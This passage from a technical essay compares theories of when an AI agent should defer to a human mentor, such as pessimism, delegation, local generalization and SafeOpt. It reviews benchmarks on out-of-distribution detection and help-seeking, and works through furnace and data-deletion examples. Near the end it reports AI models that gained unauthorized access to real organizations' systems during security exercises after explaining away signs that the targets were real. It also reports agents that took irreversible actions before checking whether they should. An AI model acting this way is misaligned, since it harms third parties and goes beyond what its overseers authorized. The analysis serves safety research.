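The payoff functions in this model can change from step to step, but the mentor's policy and L are fixed. The danger can therefore grow or shrink, but the boundary between the right and the wrong action stays where the mentor switches actions.

Suppose a software update makes a command delete files instead of moving them to a recycling folder. An administrator who has read the release notes stops approving it. The agent still has the old approvals, and the command's text has not changed, so the distance to the nearest approval is zero. No L satisfies the inequality, and the mentor's policy is no longer a fixed function of the situation.

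The obvious repair is to add the software version to the description of the situation, which helps if somebody foresaw that versions would matter. Another is to let approvals expire. If the agent starts afresh every 10,000 steps, each window is a separate short job. In two dimensions, with the earlier simplifications, the agent asks on about 22% of steps in each window, against 10% for a single job of a million steps, and that share does not fall in later windows. The bound on lost survival chance is also about 0.22 per window. Over 100 windows the bounds add up to about 22, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. A stricter threshold would lower the risk but raise the share of queries further.

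### Do unfamiliarity scores pick out the dangerous cases?

One way to get the distances is with a neural network. In 2024 Plaut and colleagues suggested modelling each distance as the score of an out-of-distribution detector, a program that rates how much an input differs from the program's training data. Several experiments since then have tested such scores in practice.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which Plaut co-wrote, uses the video game CoinRun, where the character earns a reward by reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in the test, so the trained agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. The researchers let this agent ask a second agent, trained on the test levels, to choose its action. They ran every method on 1,000 levels.

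With five of the methods, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities suggested uncertainty. All five did better than never asking. But the agent asked mostly at the far wall, after it had already missed the coin, which is too late if the miss is irreversible. The researchers then tried a detector called Deep SVDD, which learns to map familiar inputs into a small region and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. They applied it to the raw game image and, separately, to the agent's internal features. It did somewhat better than the five uncertainty methods. Asking at random moments also clearly beat those five methods and roughly matched Deep SVDD.

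To find out why, the researchers trained two helper policies on the test levels themselves, to learn when asking helps. The helper that saw the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that saw only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to ask near ledges. The researchers' explanation is that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all, since running right had always been enough to reach it. If so, a distance computed from those features is zero between a state with the coin and the same state without it, and no value of L can make a bound based on that distance tell them apart.

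This experiment used only one game, and missing a coin is not a catastrophe. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025), which Plaut also co-authored, tested 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot manipulation. A novice agent could hand control to an expert and take it back, but had never practised with the expert. The researchers tested more than 2,600 policies and scored each by its reward minus a penalty for using the expert, over a range of penalties.

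No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random often matched or beat more elaborate methods, and simple scores based on the novice's action outputs outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments. When the researchers trained helpers directly on the test conditions, those that saw the raw observations did better in 15 environments than those that saw only the novice's internal signals, so the CoinRun finding seems fairly general. The experts were programs. The score is an average over whole games, so a method could do well and still miss a rare fatal case, or do badly because it asked too often, which a cautious designer might accept.

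*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) reports more encouraging figures from tests of a controller on bodies whose physical properties have changed. A gate compares the network's encoding of the current input with the centre of the familiar inputs, and with the centres for two changes that specialist controllers have trained on. When friction or damping changed, the original controller's returns were 935 and 976, and the gate classed about 99% of cases as ordinary, so it raised few false alarms. After a change to the gears, the return was only 62.5, but the gate still classed 45.7% of cases as ordinary. With the torso twice as heavy, the return was 40.1 and the gate classed 29.8% as ordinary.

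The score clearly helps distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. But when the controller is failing, the gate still passes 30% to 46% of cases as ordinary, far more than one miss in a thousand. The designers could tighten the gate, and the number of extra false alarms would depend on how much the scores of harmful and harmless cases overlap.

### Pairs that differ in one detail

Language-model agents work with text, files and software tools, the setting of the `tar` problem. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a similar problem, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a name in the request, a field in a database or a tool. The agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. One pair asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a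 document. In the task where the agent should stop, the file is labelled 2024 but the official registry gives 2025.

An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both halves right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. Success depended little on how good a model was at the tasks themselves. Some agents carried out an irreversible step and only then noticed the reason not to. For example, one agent was told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. It cancelled first, then found that no suitable seat existed.

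Liu and colleagues did not measure distances, so their results don't show whether a model encodes the two halves of a pair as nearly identical or detects the difference and goes ahead anyway. The late refusals suggest that the second happens at least sometimes. Each model ran each task once, and GPT-5.4, which judged the written answers, was also one of the models tested. Still, even the best model failed on four pairs in ten, which is a poor result for an agent that must treat near-identical cases differently.

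In many tasks the dangerous detail is not visible at the start. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured essential information in 300 programming and database tasks. This left 1,131 gaps that an agent could close only by asking a tool, which stood in for a knowledgeable human and answered questions that targeted a gap. Four leading models solved 86–91% of the database tasks when given all the information, but 5–39% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask. On the programming tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

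Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description. A familiarity score computed on the request alone would therefore probably have missed most of the gaps. The agent would have to measure its distance from known cases repeatedly as it worked. The gaps were missing or contradictory facts, not hazards, and a task counted as failed if the agent left even one gap open, so the pass rates understate how well the agent asked questions. Trinh, Elfeki and their co-authors also found that reinforcement learning with a reward for well-aimed questions improved a smaller model's questions and its pass rate, and that the gains carried over from one kind of task to the other.

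An agent could estimate its own chance of success, instead of measuring distance, and ask for help when that chance is too low. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses a weaker model that defers to a stronger one in this way. Its regret bound depends on calibration rather than on an assumption about how risk varies. A calibrated model succeeds about 70% of the time when it puts its chances at 70%. In the paper's simulations, the method fails when calibration is poor, and the paper leaves open whether the confidence signals of current language models are good enough.

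The agent also needs a threshold below which it passes the decision to a human. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured the confidence at which language models do this, and the thresholds varied unpredictably. Two sizes of the same model, Qwen3.5, differed by 25 percentage points, and GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38. Models came close to the best possible decisions when they reasoned at length and the prompt stated the costs of an error and of a human review. Those were yes-or-no predictions with fixed, known costs. For an agent avoiding catastrophe, somebody would have to supply the cost of a mistake in each new situation, which is the quantity L was supposed to limit.

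## The two assumptions compared on the same problems

A prior over world models would give an estimate of an action's risk, because every model in the prior assigns a probability of disaster to every action. A limit on how fast risk changes gives only an upper bound on that risk, but it doesn't require a set of models. The two assumptions overlap, because some priors imply such a limit and a designer can turn one into a prior, but each conversion loses something that matters for safety.

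### One formula, two readings

SafeOpt's theory assumes that the unknown function is fixed and has a kernel norm of at most B. The regression formula it uses also has a Bayesian interpretation, in which the function is drawn at random from a prior and the kernel determines how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated.

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved one guarantee for each reading of the same algorithm, which always tries the setting with the highest upper estimate. They wanted high reward, not safety, but their proofs need what a safe algorithm needs, which is error bars that enclose the true function on every round. The width of the bars is $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations. For a function drawn from the prior over a finite set D of settings, they use

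$$\beta_t = 2\ln\frac{|D|\,t^2\pi^2}{6\delta},$$

and for a fixed function with a norm of at most B,

$$\beta_t = 2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3\frac{t}{\delta},$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the most information that t trials can give about the function.

In their simulations, Srinivas and colleagues used 1,000 settings, 1,000 trials, δ = 10% and a noise variance of 0.025. With these values, the bars for a random draw extend 6.9 standard deviations on each side by the last trial. The bars for a fixed function extend at least 660 standard deviations, not counting the norm's contribution. Most of that difference comes from a loose proof, and the later formula that Fiedler and colleagues used gives much narrower bars.

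The probability δ also means something different in each theorem. In the theorem for random draws, δ accounts for both the choice of function and the noise, so a method with δ = 10% could fail every time on one furnace in ten and never on the others. The theorem for fixed functions holds for every function within the norm bound, so its δ accounts only for the noise.

The guarantee for every function of bounded norm does not cover functions drawn from the prior. Such a function almost certainly has an infinite norm if the kernel's space of functions has infinitely many dimensions, as it does for the squared exponential kernel. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) gives a heuristic argument for this. A draw is a sum of basis functions, each multiplied by an independent standard normal number, and its squared norm would be the sum of the squares of those numbers. Each square averages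 1, so the sum of infinitely many grows without limit. The review also derives the result from a general theorem. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that neither of their guarantees for continuous ranges of settings contains the other.

On a finite grid, the prior can be translated into a norm bound, but the bound depends on the number of grid points. Take the function of smallest norm that passes through a draw's values at 100 points. Its squared norm is a sum of 100 squared independent standard normal variables, so a norm bound of B = 11.7 covers 99% of draws. With 10,000 points and the same prior, B has to be about 102. A designer who believes the prior therefore cannot derive a unique norm bound from it.

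Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, warn against concluding that the two readings conflict. Under suitable conditions, a draw from the prior belongs almost surely to the space of a slightly rougher kernel, and regression reaches the same optimal rate of convergence under either reading. They also explain that, for noiseless data, the Bayesian standard deviation σ(x) exactly equals the largest error the prediction at x can have if the true function has a norm of 1.

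Bars two standard deviations wide enclose every function with a norm of at most 2, and they also enclose about 95% of random draws at any one setting. The calculation is the same in both cases, but the guarantee depends on which assumption the designer makes. The reconciliation convincingly explains long-run accuracy, but it doesn't help someone who needs a number for B before the first trial, because the norm in the rougher space is just as unknown.

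### From a prior to a slope

Some priors do yield a Lipschitz constant. For continuous ranges of settings, Srinivas and colleagues need a kernel whose draws satisfy, in each direction,

$$\Pr[\text{steepest slope} > L] \;\le\; a\,e^{-(L/b)^2},$$

where a and b depend on the kernel. Squared exponential kernels qualify. If a = 1, a slope limit of 2.15b fails for at most 1% of draws, and one of 3.7b fails for at most one in a million.

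These numbers look reassuring because the prior gives steep slopes almost no probability. Under it, the chance of a slope of 10b is at most 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. An engineer who picked a smooth kernel because it was the software's default has assumed that such a steep cliff is practically impossible. Other priors imply no Lipschitz constant. For example, draws from the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel, a standard model of jittery processes, have no defined slope at almost any point.

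### Building a prior out of smoothness

A small example, which comes from none of the papers, shows how smoothness translates into a prior. A furnace's situation consists of a temperature and a pressure, each scaled from 0 to 1. The designer divides each range into 10 steps, which makes 100 cells, and assumes that within a cell one of two actions is always right and the other is fatal. The cells are independent, and the operator always knows the right action. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible assignments of actions to cells, so a uniform prior gives each a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

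These assignments can serve as the hypotheses of Kosoy's delegating agent. To keep the chance of discarding the true assignment to 1%, η must be about 8 × 10⁻³³. The total uncertainty is 100 ln 2, or 69.3 nats. The operator is reliable enough to allow the most favourable value of ε, just under one half. The delegation bound then permits about 4 × 10³⁴ requests for help. The regret bound that holds for every hypothesis becomes informative only at horizons of around 10¹⁸³ steps.

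Direct counting gives 100, because the agent asks once in each cell and the answer settles that cell for good. Kosoy's algorithm would do the same. In a cell where it has never asked, for each action, half of the surviving hypotheses rule it out, so the agent delegates. The operator's answer eliminates the wrong half, and the remaining hypotheses all agree about that cell. The true hypothesis never loses probability, so the agent never discards it.

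An agent that does not query in a cell and later has to act there can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right, so every method needs at least one query per visited cell. The problem itself therefore requires the 100 queries, and the remaining factor of about 4 × 10³² comes from the published bound. The bound correctly measures how much the agent has to learn, since 69.3 nats at ln 2 nats per answer is exactly 100 answers. But it must also cover cases where the hypothesis that blocks an action has a probability of only η, so that an answer teaches the agent almost nothing. In the grid, the blocking hypotheses always hold half of the probability.

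The bound for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is loose for the same reason. With a prior of 8 × 10⁻³¹ on the truth, it requires 1 − β to be about 8 × 10⁻³³, but any β of one half or more would be enough. A shortlist that holds more than half of the probability must include, for each action, a hypothesis in which that action is fatal, so both actions have a worst case of zero and the agent defers.

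Computation divides in the same way. No computer can go through 10³⁰ hypotheses one at a time, but a table with 100 entries represents the whole posterior.

Plaut and colleagues observe that Kosoy assumes finitely many states and so avoids the exponential dependence on dimension that is typical of learning by similarity. In the translated problem, that dependence returns inside ln N. Ten measurements with ten steps each make 10 billion cells, so an agent that visits them all makes 10 billion queries. Neither approach avoids this dependence unless the agent knows more about the problem than that nearby situations are alike.

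A prior is a good way to express such knowledge. If the designer knows that temperature is irrelevant and that the operator closes the valve above some pressure, only 11 hypotheses remain. The agent then needs at most ten queries, and the delegation bound falls to about 12,000. Plaut and colleagues' agent gets this kind of knowledge from the known class of policies, which is why their guarantee needs such a class in addition to local generalization.

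### Between the grid points

The grid requires the mentor's action to be exactly right throughout a cell, which is a stronger assumption than that the action is nearly as safe in nearby situations. Suppose the operator's real boundary lies at a pressure of 0.45, in the middle of a column. Ten of the 100 cells then contain situations on both sides of it, so all 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses are false.

The agent asks once in each of those ten cells and applies the answer to the whole cell, even though half of the cell needs the other action. Since it never asks there again, it sees no evidence against its list of hypotheses. If it did ask on both sides of the boundary, every hypothesis would drop to probability zero and Bayes' rule would have nothing left to rescale, which would at least make it obvious that the list was wrong.

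If situations are spread evenly, the agent acts wrongly on about 5% of steps. If wrong actions are fatal right up to the boundary, the agent soon dies. Under local generalization, copying an answer lowers the survival probability by at most L times the distance, which here never exceeds a cell's diagonal. For a job of 10,000 steps with L = 0.01, the 500 wrong actions lower the survival probability by at most 0.71 in total, which is still a poor guarantee. Dividing each range into 50 intervals reduces this bound to 0.03, but the agent may need 2,500 queries, a quarter of the job. With this finer grid, the uniform prior gives each hypothesis a mass of about 10⁻⁷⁵³.

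The designer can therefore use a grid prior as an approximation, but only smoothness makes its errors tolerable. Adding hypotheses with slanted or curved boundaries would help only if the real boundary had one of the added shapes.

### An agent that can delete data

A company uses an agent to free disk space on its servers. For each storage volume (a section of a disk), the agent can delete the contents, leave them alone or ask a human operator to decide. Deleting the only copy of something the company needs is a catastrophe.

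In the prior-based approach, the designers write down rules that might describe which volumes the company no longer needs. One rule is that volumes with "tmp" in their names are disposable, another is that volumes nobody has opened for 90 days are disposable, and a third is that volumes are disposable once their owner has left. The agent asks the operator whenever the rules it has not yet eliminated disagree, so it may need only a few queries. It has to assume that one of the rules is true.

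Suppose instead that the real rule is to keep certain records for seven years because auditors may demand them. The agent finds a volume called "tmp-export" that holds such records. Nobody has opened it for 200 days, and its owner has left. All the rules on the agent's list permit deletion, so the agent deletes the volume without asking.

The regularity-based agent describes each volume by a few measurements, such as size, age and time since last use, and copies the operator's decision about the most similar volume. When nothing similar is on record, it asks the operator. It has to assume that similar volumes are about equally safe to delete. If its measurements don't show that a volume holds audit records, "tmp-export" looks just like a hundred volumes that the operator has approved, and the agent deletes it too.

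The two agents behave differently when the audit status is visible, for example as a label that no earlier volume has had. The prior-based agent ignores the label because none of its rules mentions it. The regularity-based agent would ask for help, because a reasonable distance measure would place the volume far from all the recorded cases. Similarity can thus protect against a danger that no rule covers, provided that the danger shows up in the description. The prior-based agent does better when small differences matter. A rule can classify "db-prod" as live customer data and "db-test" as not, while a distance measure based on spelling puts them close together.

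A records manager could check the prior-based assumption by reading the three rules, and could notice the missing one in a minute. This gets harder as the list grows, and it no longer works when a neural network replaces the list. Nobody can check the regularity-based assumption by reading the distance measure, but the operator can test it on pairs of similar volumes. If the two volumes call for the same decision in all of 300 randomly chosen pairs, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such pairs disagree. That still allows up to ten wrong deletions in a thousand. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 pairs.

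The prior-based agent gets a warning if the operator's answers contradict every rule, but it asks only where the rules disagree, so it may never get an answer that contradicts them all. With the furnace valve, the list of rules fitted perfectly until the valve broke. The regularity-based agent gets a warning when it meets something unlike its records, but not when a dangerous volume resembles a safe one. Both agents would benefit from asking about a few randomly chosen volumes that they are confident about. Plaut and colleagues' agent already does this to train its learner, although these queries will seldom hit a rare exception.

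### When the operator slips

Suppose the operator, tired at the end of a shift, deletes a volume of audit records that the agent has referred to him. Those records are lost, but the agent's later behavior depends on its theory's assumption about the mentor.

Kosoy requires an advisor who never enters a trap, so the true hypothesis gives the operator's deletion a probability of zero. Once the deletion happens, Bayes' rule permanently eliminates that hypothesis. The agent is left with false hypotheses under which the deletion was safe, and it may now delete similar volumes itself.

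Plaut and colleagues allow a fallible mentor but require the mentor to follow one fixed policy from a known class. A slip violates that requirement, though less drastically. If the agent had asked because the volume was unfamiliar, the deletion enters its records, and the agent may copy it for any volume within the threshold distance. If it had asked at a random moment, the learner only divides by e the weights of the policies that didn't match the mentor's answer, and later answers can make up for the slip.

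Cohen and Hutter make the weakest assumption, which is only that the mentor's policy is on a countable list. That list can include policies that make mistakes at random. After the slip, the agent is no longer protected against the event "someone deletes audit records", because that event has now happened, but it is still protected against every simple event that hasn't happened yet.

They also point out a weakness in a related arrangement, in which the mentor watches the agent and steps in when necessary. The mentor may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if he would never have come up with it himself. For example, an operator who would not write a script that wipes the archive might still approve a 400-line script that does. The theorems avoid this problem because the mentor chooses the action. Many real systems ask for approval instead, which makes the assumption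 of a trustworthy mentor harder to satisfy.

### When a test resembles reality

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a real case of models being wrong about their situation. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of the company's models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during security exercises. The instructions said that the exercises were simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

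This initially appears to be a clear counterexample to gradual risk. Designers deliberately make tests resemble reality, so a distance measure based on appearance puts a simulated target close to a real one, even though only an attack on the real one harms anyone. No moderate L allows such a large difference in harm over such a short distance.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) corrected the first account and added a fourth incident. The models had considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, but their reasoning was biased towards explaining it away. Test and reality therefore looked only partly alike, and a measure that gave enough weight to this evidence would have distinguished them.

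A simple Bayesian calculation shows how much those clues should have changed an agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent initially gives "this is the real internet" a probability of one in 10,000, because its instructions say otherwise, and each clue is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After two clues the probability is about 1%, and after four it is about even. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.999 would include the real internet on its shortlist from the second clue onwards. In this example, the agent recovers in time even though its prior is badly wrong.

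An agent that starts by giving the real internet a probability of one in 10,000 recovers only if it weighs the clues correctly. If it treats every clue as equally likely in both worlds, its probability stays at one in 10,000 however many clues it sees. Anthropic showed separate copies of one model the outputs from its run, without the preceding context, and the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system than the model had been during the exercise. Cohen and Hutter's bounds and Kosoy's both assume that the agent applies Bayes' rule exactly, so they don't cover an agent that misjudges the clues.

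Another model did recognise that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic reran parts of that transcript with added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A mentor's role is to answer questions like whether an attack is authorized, but no human took a turn during these runs. Asking might not have been enough, because Anthropic's staff and its testing partner did not know about the open connection, and someone who answered from memory would probably have confirmed that it was all a simulation. Both approaches rely on a mentor who knows the situation at least as well as the agent does.

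These incidents are weak evidence about how often such failures occur, because Anthropic was assessing its own models, the incidents were not a controlled comparison, and the evaluation organisation METR had not yet reported on its independent investigation. They do show that an agent can have the information it needs to tell two situations apart and still treat them as the same.

### The methods side by side

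The table sets out the mentor-based methods together with SafeOpt, which uses measurements where the others use a mentor.

| | Pessimism (Cohen and Hutter) | Delegation (Kosoy) | Local generalization (Plaut and colleagues) | SafeOpt with a norm bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The true world is on a countable list, along with its altered copies | One of N pairs of world and advisor is true, and there are finitely many states | Advice stays nearly as good in similar situations, and the mentor's policy is in a known class | The safety margin is smooth under the chosen kernel |
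| Constant | Prior mass of the altered world | N, and the advisor's chance ε of acting optimally | L, with the number of dimensions n | Norm bound B |
| Demands on the mentor | His policy is on the agent's list | He never enters a trap, in any state, and acts optimally with probability above ε | He follows one fixed policy, and the agent is only about as safe as he is | No mentor, but safe starting settings and measured margins |
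| Cost in queries | The chance of asking goes to zero, at no known rate | At most of order ln N/(ηε) in a lifetime | Of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ in T steps | None, but the search needs trials |
| Computation | Intractable in general | Checks up to N hypotheses at each step | Weights for a set of policies that grows as $T^d$, where d is the dimension of the policy class | Checks a grid, which is impractical beyond about three dimensions |
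| Typical failure | The truth is missing, or the altered copy has too little mass, and the agent stops asking | The truth is missing, or one slip by the advisor eliminates it | A dangerous situation looks familiar, and the agent copies an old answer | The true norm exceeds B, and the agent tries an unsafe setting |
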